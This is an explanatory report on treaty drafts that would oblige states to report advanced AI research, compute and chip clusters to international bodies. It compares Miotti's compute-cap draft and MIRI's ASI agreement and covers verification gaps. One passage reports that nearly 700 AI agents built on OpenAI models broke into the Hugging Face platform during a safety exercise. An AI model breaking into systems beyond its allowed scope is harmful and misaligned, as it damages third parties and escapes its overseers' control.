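# Reporting advanced AI research to an international body: disclosure, verification and enforcement in treaty drafts

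## What a duty to report AI research would involve, and where the law stands

Several draft treaties on advanced artificial intelligence would oblige governments to tell an international organisation about AI work on their territory. Scholars and policy institutes wrote most of these drafts, and none of them is law. Arms control already uses this approach. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, declare their chemical weapons and certain chemical plants to an organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors then visit. AI research fits this approach less easily because much of it consists of code, ideas and computer time. A government that wanted to declare all of it would first have to find out what its own companies and universities were doing.

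The drafts mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which greatly exceeds people in nearly all of them. The definitions of both vary between drafts, and the wording can decide whether a laboratory has anything to report. Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable or controllable. Capability research makes them more capable or cheaper to build, whatever the researchers intend, and a single project can be both kinds of research.

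The rest of the vocabulary comes from treaty practice. A state party is a state that has ratified a treaty and must therefore obey it. The receiving body is the organisation that collects its reports. A declaration is a formal report on activities, sites or research. It is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the state had to report. Verification covers all the ways others check that a state keeps its obligations.

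### Sharing findings and disclosing danger

"Reporting safety research" can mean either of two duties. One is a duty to share findings. If researchers devised a test that shows when an AI model is concealing its reasoning, for example, their government would pass the test on so that laboratories elsewhere could use it. A government might delay, perhaps to protect a company's commercial lead, but it would gain little by lying.

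Unlike a duty to share safety research, a duty to disclose advanced work covers whether a laboratory is training a model of a certain size, where, for what purpose and with what precautions. Other states want this information so that they can judge the danger themselves. Verification matters far more for this duty, because the state that holds the information may have military and commercial reasons to hide it. A government could fully meet the duty to share safety research by publishing every safety paper its scientists wrote, and still keep its most dangerous project secret.

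The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described both sharing and a narrow form of disclosure in a speech on 10 November 2026 about talks with China. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, which is sharing. He also said that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which is disclosure only after something has gone wrong. A duty to disclose research would apply earlier, while the work was under way or only planned.

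### Five steps, and one project followed through them

A duty to report AI research needs a rule that sets out what states must report, a declaration, a check on the declaration, a finding on whether the state complied, and a consequence if it did not. The example below, in which the company, the treaty and all the figures are invented, shows how much each step has to do.

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare, in advance, every training run that will use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This measure, training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it. Northlake, an AI company in a state party, plans to train a model that can do much of the work of an AI researcher. It will run 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip will average 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a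 second. The total is about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, three times the threshold, so the rule covers the run. It does not cover a small Northlake team looking for ways to train models with less compute, because that team's experiments use a thousandth as much compute as the run. If the team succeeds, next year's model may need far fewer operations and fall below the threshold too.

The treaty binds the state, not the company, so the government can declare the run only if it has some domestic means of making Northlake report it to a ministry. The ministry then sends the receiving body the run's location, number of chips, planned compute and purpose.

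Inspectors count the chips, compare electricity records with the stated length of the run, and find that everything in the declaration is correct. But Northlake has also rented another 50,000 chips of the same kind in a second city for 90 days, and is training a sister model there with about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That run is also over the threshold, and the declaration omits it. The first site may reveal nothing about the second. To find the second run, inspectors would need a reason to look in that city and a right to go there, such as a right to make challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that another party or the receiving body finds suspicious, whether or not the state declared them. Even then, a visit that finds nothing rules out only the site visited, so it is much harder to establish that a declaration is complete than that it is correct.

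If the inspectors do find the second run, somebody still has to rule on whether the state broke the treaty. The government might reply that Northlake never told the ministry, which would make this a failure of domestic control and perhaps not a deception. Or it might argue that the second site held two separate runs of 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each below the threshold, in which case the dispute is over what counts as a "run". The treaty has to settle beforehand who decides (the receiving body's staff, a vote of the parties, or a court) and how much proof they need. The consequence could then range from a deadline for correcting the declaration to trade restrictions or the loss of voting rights, but other states will have trouble agreeing on any of these if the finding is unclear.

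### What is in force in December 2026

No binding treaty requires states to report AGI or ASI research to an international body, though some national and state laws make companies report to domestic authorities. Three international or quasi-international arrangements come up often in this context and need a closer look.

The closest existing treaty to a reporting treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it on 17 May 2024. TRT World, in *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, called it the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI. Under the adopted text (Council of Europe, 2024), however, the convention becomes binding only about three months after five signatories,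 including at least three members of the organisation, have formally consented to it, usually by ratifying it. Signing alone does not count as consent.

The European Union, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast (*Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*). Armenia signed on 28 January 2026, according to Report (*Armenia signs CoE's AI convention*, 2026). The European Parliament has approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of the EU still had to give final approval after that vote, according to the Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua (*Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). It remains uncertain whether the convention had enough ratifications to be in force in December 2026.

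For AGI research the answer would change little, because the convention's reporting duty concerns something else. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of representatives of the member governments, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report describes what the government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. It might describe a new statute or a supervisory office. It need not name a laboratory, a model or a training run. (The convention also uses the word "declaration", but for a statement that a state makes on signing or ratifying about how it will deal with private companies.)

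The exemptions exclude most of the activity that a treaty on AGI would be meant to cover. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence falls outside it. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Northlake's run would probably fall under this research exemption while the model stayed in the laboratory. Two provisions apply despite the research exemption. Article 13 calls on parties to allow, as appropriate, controlled environments in which developers can test AI systems under official supervision, but it doesn't mention reporting abroad. Article 25 requires parties to exchange useful information on AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including "risks and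 effects that have arisen in research contexts". This resembles the duty to share findings, but it applies only "as appropriate" and only between the parties.

The convention also provides little for the later steps. Each party sets up its own independent domestic oversight, and international inspectors have no right of entry. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Conference can restrict a state's participation on grounds tied to serious breaches of the Council of Europe's founding principles, but not for a missed or false report.

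The United States and China have a dialogue on AI but, so far, no treaty. Officials of the two countries held a first round of AI talks in September 2026, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported together with their trade consultations. Days later, after President Trump received President Xi at the White House, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September directs US officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue is about AI in general rather than ASI in particular.

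The same summit produced the agreement on an incident channel. As InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House's announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Of the five steps, the rule is therefore still missing. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that the two sides would probably use the channel if an AI agent acting on its own broke into websites or other online systems in one of the two countries. Something similar had already happened when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI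 models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during what VOA called a safety exercise. A working channel might have carried news of that break-in to Beijing, but it would not have given anyone advance notice of the exercise.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according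 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has separately said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a reporting treaty that includes the United States looks distant for now.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the dialogue's next round for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place or what came of it. It was meant to work out further details of cooperation, so even a successful meeting could have fallen well short of creating a duty to declare research.

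The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an agreement between President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. No other government takes part. The companies commit to internal controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. These commitments are voluntary for now, though the text, as quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

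The accord has something like a reporting line, but it ends inside the company. The internal teams and the outside auditor report to the board committee, and the signatories do not accept a common government-appointed auditor or settle on a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Such audits could produce records that a government might one day use in a declaration, but the accord does not oblige a company to hand them over or the US government to pass them abroad.

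Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that, even without a new treaty, states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They derive this duty from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against irreversible harm. Even if courts and governments accepted this argument, the duty to regulate would not specify what a state must report, to whom and by when.

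## Reporting duties in treaty drafts from 2016 to 2023

The early treaty proposals on advanced AI mostly leave open what a state must report, to whom and by when. They focus more on whether states should ban AGI and ASI, develop them jointly or limit them in some other way. They also vary widely in how fully they are drafted as legal texts. Some are little more than arguments for a treaty, while *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains fourteen articles, some of which would oblige governments to report where their AI chips are.

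### Joint research under licence

In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), the Canadian lawyers Castel and Castel asked what international law could do about machines more intelligent than people. They thought a ban on creating such machines was unlikely because the United States, China and Russia would want the economic benefits, and because, in their view, history shows that blocking research does not stop a technology from developing. They also thought international conventions restricting research on superintelligence would be "difficult to monitor and control".

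Castel and Castel explain the difficulty more fully in a passage on autonomous weapons. If states banned these weapons, almost any computer engineer with a personal computer could still develop the hardware and software in secret, far from international inspectors, even for a government that had signed the ban. States could adapt the inspection system used against the spread of nuclear weapons, but Castel and Castel doubt that it would keep cheats from gaining a strategic advantage over states that obeyed. They note that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, despite its safeguards, raised fears in Israel of covert work.

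Castel and Castel also consider Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions insufficient for autonomous weapons. The article requires a state that develops a new weapon to determine whether international law prohibits it. The state carries out this review itself and need not show anyone the result.

They would prefer all UN members to research superintelligence together, as groups of countries have done with the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. Superintelligence would become the common heritage of mankind, a legal status that the law of the sea gives to the deep seabed. Public and private organisations would need a licence to work on it, and an international authority would control their work.

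This proposal contains no duty to report research. Licensing would probably still lead to some disclosure, because an authority needs information about the work it licenses. Seabed mining companies, for instance, must submit a plan of work before they may start. With licensing, laboratories would provide information as well as their governments. Joint projects would also make some reporting unnecessary, since foreign scientists in a shared laboratory can see the work for themselves.

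The doubt about monitoring a ban applies just as much to the licensing system. Someone hiding a project will not apply for a licence, and a government can take part in the shared laboratory while running another of its own. Castel and Castel do not explain how the authority would find unlicensed work. They do argue that collaboration would lower the risk of conflict between states building rival machines, which might weaken the motive to cheat, but they concede that agreement outside groups of allies can be difficult.

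### Rules about what an AI is for

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) were concerned about an AGI arms race. They thought AGI was still out of reach, but used the history of other powerful technologies developed by several countries to look for ways to manage it without making the world less stable. Among other things, they proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty", which the United Nations would sponsor and its members would ratify. According to Carayannis and Draper's *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), it would establish that states create only altruistic ASIs. Neither that summary nor the abstract of the 2018 paper mentions a duty to disclose research.

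A treaty of this kind would need extensive disclosure, because the size of a data centre doesn't show whether an AI is altruistic. The receiving body would have to know what goals the developers had tried to give the model and how it behaved in tests, and it would need an agreed idea of altruism to judge them by. Carayannis and Draper expect political leaders to impose national goals on whatever system their country builds, even if its programmers meant it to serve everyone. A state's declaration that its model was benevolent could therefore become false within a month if officials ordered changes, so states would have to report again every time someone altered the model's goals.

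Carayannis and Draper propose two treaties. Under the Universal Global Peace Treaty, states would promise not to declare or wage war on each other, with or without AI. The separate Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention has 15 articles, like the Biological Weapons Convention, and its main article follows that convention's wording. Each party undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" cyberweapons, AGI weapons or ASI weapons.

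The paper quotes only this clause of the convention and puts the full text in an online annex. It describes no duty to report research. No article of the Biological Weapons Convention itself requires regular declarations. Article V commits the parties to consult each other when a problem arises, and Article VI lets a state that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council and submit its evidence. If an AI convention relied on the same two procedures, nothing would happen until another state had grounds for suspicion. Satellite pictures might provide those grounds for a factory or a missile, but probably not for a training run inside an ordinary data centre.

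The main article's wording also limits what a state could have to report. It does not contain the word "research", and it bans AGI only as a weapon. Northlake, the invented company from the earlier example, could train a model to do office work or AI research without coming under the convention. Yet Carayannis and Draper see a serious danger that politicians will divert a civilian AGI project to military ends. If they are right, such a project may stay civilian until a late stage, and a reporting duty that began only when it became a weapon would give other states very little warning.

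The companion peace treaty does have a complaints procedure, under which states would take complaints of treaty breaches to the United Nations instead of going to war over them. An earlier version, in Draper's *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2020), attached this procedure to two of five optional protocols, of which a state had to accept at least one. Those two protocols dealt with war between states and with declaring war, so a complaint under them would not have been about hidden research. The treaty applied only to states, which in Draper's words "avoids the thorny problem of non-state actors". This is a large omission for AGI, since companies do much of the most advanced work.

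Reporting plays a small part in these two treaties because Carayannis and Draper rely mainly on reputation. They draw on conforming instrumentalism, a theory Mantilla developed in 2017 from British and American archives on the 1949 Geneva Conventions. According to the theory, states join such treaties partly out of self-interest and partly to win the approval of other states. Carayannis and Draper argue that a peace treaty would signal a government's intentions to its rivals and perhaps to a future ASI, and that a state that used an ASI to wage war would meet universal condemnation "once detected".

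That argument depends on someone detecting violations, preferably before the war. Carayannis and Draper point out that states rarely violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, but undiscovered violations can't be counted, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. In a later chapter, Carayannis (2023) concedes that a major power could conspire to avoid the cyberweapons and AI treaty, and offers the wider peace treaty as a partial solution.

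It is also unclear whether more disclosure would slow a race to build ASI. Carayannis and Draper repeat a list of ways to slow such a race that includes "increasing or decreasing information exchange and level of openness". A report might reassure a rival that had feared the worst, but it might equally make the rival hurry by showing that it was behind. Carayannis and Draper favour greater openness, but a reporting treaty would have to specify which facts go to every party and which stay with the receiving body.

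### What Miotti's compute cap would make states report

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) appeared in 2023 as a "treaty blueprint". Miotti names TAISC, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as sources of principles for his own draft, but he does not say which principles came from which source. A 2025 forum post on treaty proposals, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, cites TAISC and two papers that Miotti co-wrote.

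Miotti's draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, sets two limits on training compute. States would prohibit all systems above 10<sup>24</sup> operations (the Moratorium Threshold), for both civilian and military use. They would regulate systems between 10<sup>21</sup> operations (the Danger Threshold) and 10<sup>24</sup>, and developers of these systems would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. AGI and ASI would be illegal at any size. The draft defines AGI as AI "that achieves human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks".

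These limits are low compared with the Northlake example. Northlake's planned run is about 310 times the Moratorium Threshold and would cross it in about seven hours. Even the company's small team working on cheaper training would fall in the regulated range. However, the draft counts only 32-bit operations, and developers now do most of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit form. Read literally, the definition would leave most of Northlake's run uncounted.

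Since large runs would be illegal, no state would declare one in advance. The reports would instead help other states see where an illegal run could take place and who might be attempting it.

The plainest duty is in Article V of Miotti's draft, which requires each state party to report the amount and location of its "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". This has an advantage over a duty to declare training runs, because Northlake's government would have to list the data centre in the second city for the chips in it, whoever had rented them. Inspectors would know that the building existed, although the declaration would not have to show who was using the chips or for what.

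The draft does not say how many chips make a large concentration. "Advanced hardware" covers any chip that developers can use to build a system above the Danger Threshold. A single chip of Northlake's kind, averaging 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, would reach that threshold in 29 days, so most modern AI chips would probably qualify. A thousand of them would reach the Moratorium Threshold in the same time. If the parties agreed to report only sites with more than 10,000 chips, a company could complete an illegal run in three days at a site just under the limit, and its government would have had no duty to report the site.

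The draft also does not require governments to declare finished models to anyone, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention makes states declare the weapons they hold when they join. A government would still need to know which models its companies already had, because the draft prohibits possessing and using systems above the Moratorium Threshold as well as developing them.

Article II also requires a state to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats and tell the UN Security Council whenever it suspects that "an individual or group" is developing or using a highly dangerous system, or trying to. The phrase fits a company or a criminal gang better than a government's own military laboratory, which the government is unlikely to report. The Security Council is also an awkward recipient because the United States, China and Russia, the three states that Castel and Castel expected to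 want to act without restrictions, can each veto any action on a report.

Under Article VIII, national leaders would have a hotline, and states would report evidence of dangerous AI development, insights about dangerous capabilities and suspected violations of the treaty. Civilian developers would have a similar channel and would have to share the same kinds of information. The requirement to report insights resembles a duty to share safety findings. If Northlake's testers discovered that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would have to report it, even if the model's training run was small enough to be legal. Article IV contains a looser provision for states to share information "in good faith" about how they monitor AI, and it doesn't name a recipient.

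None of these duties has a deadline or a reporting interval. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives a new party 30 days to make its first declarations. Under Miotti's draft, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year. They could update their hardware figures at that meeting, but the draft requires them only to review the thresholds and how the treaty is working.

The body that receives reports would not exist at the start, because Article VI only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith over an international agency. That agency would verify compliance, study powerful AI systems and adjust both thresholds. It could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and ASI safely. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it, so two governments could owe hardware reports before they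 had agreed on an agency to receive them. The states that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 had an easier task, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already existed for eleven years. Article V also recognises the need for a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate inside a country, but leaves its terms to later negotiation.

Miotti's draft addresses completeness in Article V, which requires the reporting procedure to allow for the detection of undeclared or secret facilities but gives no method. Under this draft, the most promising way to find a hidden site is probably a report from an employee. Article VIII requires "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers, whom Article I defines as people who report unlawful or dangerous development either to the state where it is happening or to "a trusted international agency".

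The definition would cover a Northlake employee who told the ministry about the second data centre. It works much less well for a scientist in a secret government laboratory. Until the parties set up their agency or agreed that an existing body counted as trusted, the definition would cover the scientist only for reports to the government that was hiding the laboratory. It would not cover a scientist who went to a newspaper or a foreign government. The draft also lets each state decide what protection is appropriate, and names no penalty for a state that fails to report.

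### From research to computing power

The table sets out the reporting terms of the five proposals. Miotti's draft has three rows because its duties differ in content and recipient.

| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castel and Castel (2016) | Nobody, though laboratories would need a licence | No reporting duty | An international authority would control licensed work | No schedule |
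| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) | The abstract mentions no reporting duty | – | – | – |
| Carayannis and Draper (2022) | States, by complaint under the companion peace treaty | Breaches of the peace treaty | United Nations | When a complaint arises |
| TAISC (2023) | Miotti cites it without describing its reporting terms | – | – | – |
| Miotti (2023), hardware | States | Amount and location of large concentrations of AI chips | "Relevant international authorities" | No interval |
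| Miotti (2023), suspects | States | People or groups they suspect of dangerous AI development or use | UN Security Council | When suspicion arises |
| Miotti (2023), dangers | States and civilian developers | Dangerous development or capabilities, suspected violations | Hotline and a similar channel for developers | No deadline |

The Castels' example of an engineer with a personal computer helps explain why a treaty writer would focus on computing power. An engineer can devise a better training method at home without any inspector seeing it, but a model above the Moratorium Threshold takes a building full of chips and the electricity to run them. One of Northlake's chips, working alone, would need about 79 years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Governments can count chips, and inspectors can visit buildings. To verify a promise to do only benevolent research, or never to build an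 AGI weapon, they would have to judge ideas and intentions.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had already proposed in 2023 that an international organisation oversee a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of compute. In the treaty draft, Miotti calls compute a proxy for what a model can do, and Article III describes it as imperfect. Because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, the parties would review the thresholds every year and expect to lower them.

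Lower thresholds would make reporting harder. If the parties cut the limit to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a hundred of Northlake's chips could exceed it in a month, and states would have to declare far smaller sites. At 10<sup>21</sup>, a single chip could exceed the limit in the same time. Counting chips would then lose most of its advantage, and inspectors would again have to look for individual engineers with a single computer.

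Hardware reports also reveal little about the research that makes lower thresholds necessary. Miotti's draft defines "algorithmic improvement" to include any advance that reduces the compute needed for advanced AI, but none of its later articles uses the term. Northlake's small team would have to satisfy national safety rules for the models it trained. But if it found a way to train next year's model with a tenth of the compute, no clause would clearly require it to tell its government, or its government to tell anyone else.

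Later drafters have tried to cover that research too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would prohibit research that advances toward ASI and research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

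## Reporting duties in drafts since 2025

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, sets out reporting duties in far more detail than Miotti's draft. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI published a revised text that November in a report of more than fifty pages. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the November thresholds and institutions. A 16-page paper by Scher and colleagues under the same title appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

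The agreement would stop progress towards ASI until it can resume safely, which could take decades. It defines ASI as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could inspect a laboratory for that ability, under Article II any AI development that breaks the agreement's training limits without authorisation is presumed to be an attempt to build ASI. Inspectors would have to establish how much computing a project used, but not its purpose.

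### A council of two

Under the November text, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are only the United States and China, which decide by consensus and may admit others later. Reports go to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), and the Council appoints its Director-General for four years. The CTB's divisions track chips, check how data centres use them, classify research and collect information.

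The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size at which a chip cluster counts, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. A government might therefore have to report something that it did not have to report the month before. Such changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, and Article X obliges the CTB to give both of them everything it receives, unfiltered. Other parties would in effect be reporting to these two countries, with no matching right in the text to see what those two declare. Scher and colleagues think neither power would accept an agreement it could not check with its own analysts. They are probably right, but this arrangement gives a middle-sized country with a good AI laboratory a reason to stay out.

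Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, raises a separate difficulty because many states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

### Chips and data centres

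Article V requires a state to declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory has. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, so an owner could not avoid the duty by spreading them over several rooms.

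Each state must give the CTB a register of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. Within the same 120 days, the state must bring the clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters may have to move into bigger centres, and their owners would then use them remotely. To move AI chips later, a state must notify the CTB 14 days ahead and wait for its approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB has overseen their destruction.

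Northlake's two sites, with 100,000 and 50,000 chips, would have to be on the register. So would a separate cluster of 100 chips for its small research team.

The 120-day deadline looks too short. Under the timeline in an appendix to the report, the authorities would start monitoring clusters larger than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. All owners should have come forward by then, but the timeline allows about two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100. A government could therefore submit its first register in good faith and still leave out many small clusters it had not found. Article V makes no allowance for this, and the CTB would struggle to tell whether a missing cluster had been overlooked or concealed.

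Smuggling widens the gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. Even a Chinese ministry that wanted to register these chips might be unable to trace them.

Under Article VI, the CTB itself gathers information on new chips by coordinating monitoring of the factories that make memory and logic chips and of later testing, packaging and assembly. Monitoring continues until each chip is installed in a declared cluster, and a plant that cannot be monitored this way must stop making AI chips. The plan is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. The CTB could check whether national registers are complete by comparing them with factory records,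 a check that Miotti's draft lacks.

Article VII covers how chips are used. Data-centre operators may have to declare their workloads, and the CTB can have a declared workload rerun to check the declaration. It can also use inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If these methods can't rule out forbidden training, the operator must switch the chips off. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, might give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automated checks.

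### Training runs

Article IV requires a state to report any training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations or more (the Monitored Threshold) to the CTB before the run starts, whether a public body or a private company conducts it. Smaller runs require no report. The state must prevent all runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations (the Strict Threshold).

A lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> operations applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model and includes any training of a model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had built between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and anyone can download many of them. The agreement could stop large modifications to these models, though it could not undo their creation or release.

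The agreement counts operations both as their 16-bit equivalent and as the total in whatever format the developer uses, then takes the higher figure. A developer therefore could not exclude a run from the count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which a literal reading of Miotti's 32-bit definition would allow.

Northlake's planned run of 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be illegal. Its small team's experiments, at about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, would be legal only with a report and approval. Northlake could try to split them into runs below 10<sup>22</sup>, but the definition of a training run includes a large-scale search over many training settings if the search changes the model's parameters. Dividing a project into such a search therefore wouldn't avoid the rules, but it remains unclear when two similar runs at different sites count as one.

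The report on a run must contain all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. CTB staff look at the data under supervision, at the facility or through a secure system, and inspectors may not take any data away. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the CTB maintains. While the run is under way, the CTB can request intermediate copies of the model, and it can order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

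This is a lot to disclose for fairly modest work. Sixteen H100s can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, and 100,000 of them would need less than two minutes. A Canadian company that wanted to train a model with this much computation would first have to show its code to officials of two foreign governments. Scher and colleagues allow the CTB to make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, either by permitting larger runs or by presuming approval for smaller ones.

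A state that discovers an unreported run above the thresholds must also report and halt it. Article XI requires a state to acknowledge another party's question about a suspected breach within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification.

### Research results

The duties on research are looser. Under Article VIII, the CTB's Research Controls division classifies each restricted research activity as Banned or Controlled. States must monitor Controlled Research and make all of it "available" to the division. The article sets no interval for this and does not specify whether "available" means source code, laboratory notes or a summary.

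A state that complies has no Banned Research to declare unless someone discovers a forbidden result by accident. Article IX requires every state to set up a secure system for researchers to report such "inadvertent discoveries" to the division. These reports have no deadline either. The division can also gather information itself, for instance by interviewing researchers.

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because research results have no agreed unit that can be registered the way chips are by serial number. But a deadline for reporting an accidental discovery would have been easy to add.

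### Changes between September and November

The September version had the same compute thresholds, the same limit of 16 H100s and the same deadlines for the register. It differed mainly in who would receive the information and who could act on it. (The two versions also define restricted research differently.)

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving body | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | Coalition Technical Body (CTB) |
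| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| Contents of a training-run report | Training code and a compute estimate, with supervised access to data | Training code, training data and a compute estimate |
| Approval of a run | Automatic after 30 days without a response, though the agency can extend the period | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
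| Information about a declared run | Stays with the agency unless the run breaks the treaty | Goes to the United States and China |
| Transfer of chips | 14 days' notice, and the agency may observe | 14 days' notice, and the CTB must approve |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |

Under the September terms, the agency's staff would not have shared a Chinese company's training code unless the run broke the treaty. Companies would probably have found this easier to accept, but the American government would have had to trust the agency's judgement about China, the country the government most wanted to watch. Automatic approval was also risky, because a short-staffed agency could have let a dangerous run through by failing to respond or extend the period.

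The change to the vote on inspections weakens the November version more seriously. In September's council of 15, a great power that wanted to block an inspection would have needed allies. The November Council has only two members, the United States and China, and the text does not exclude the inspected state from the vote, so each can veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services. Whether a country had reported everything would therefore be hardest to establish for the United States and China, whose secret projects would matter most.

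### The drafters' answers to objections

Scher and colleagues raise and answer several objections. One is that states could submit chips for monitoring voluntarily, which would be easier politically. They reply that some owners would refuse, and that the United States and China would each still assume the other was hiding chips.

Another objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that states could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and records of who does what research. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable ASI would give enormous power to perhaps ten people or fewer. They suggest that narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency could limit abuse. This answer will persuade people who already expect ASI soon. Anyone else is being asked to accept the certain harm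 of monitoring researchers in order to avoid a speculative one. The draft articles also leave most of the protections to later national law.

They also accept that verification could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but they think a ten per cent chance of human extinction outweighs both.

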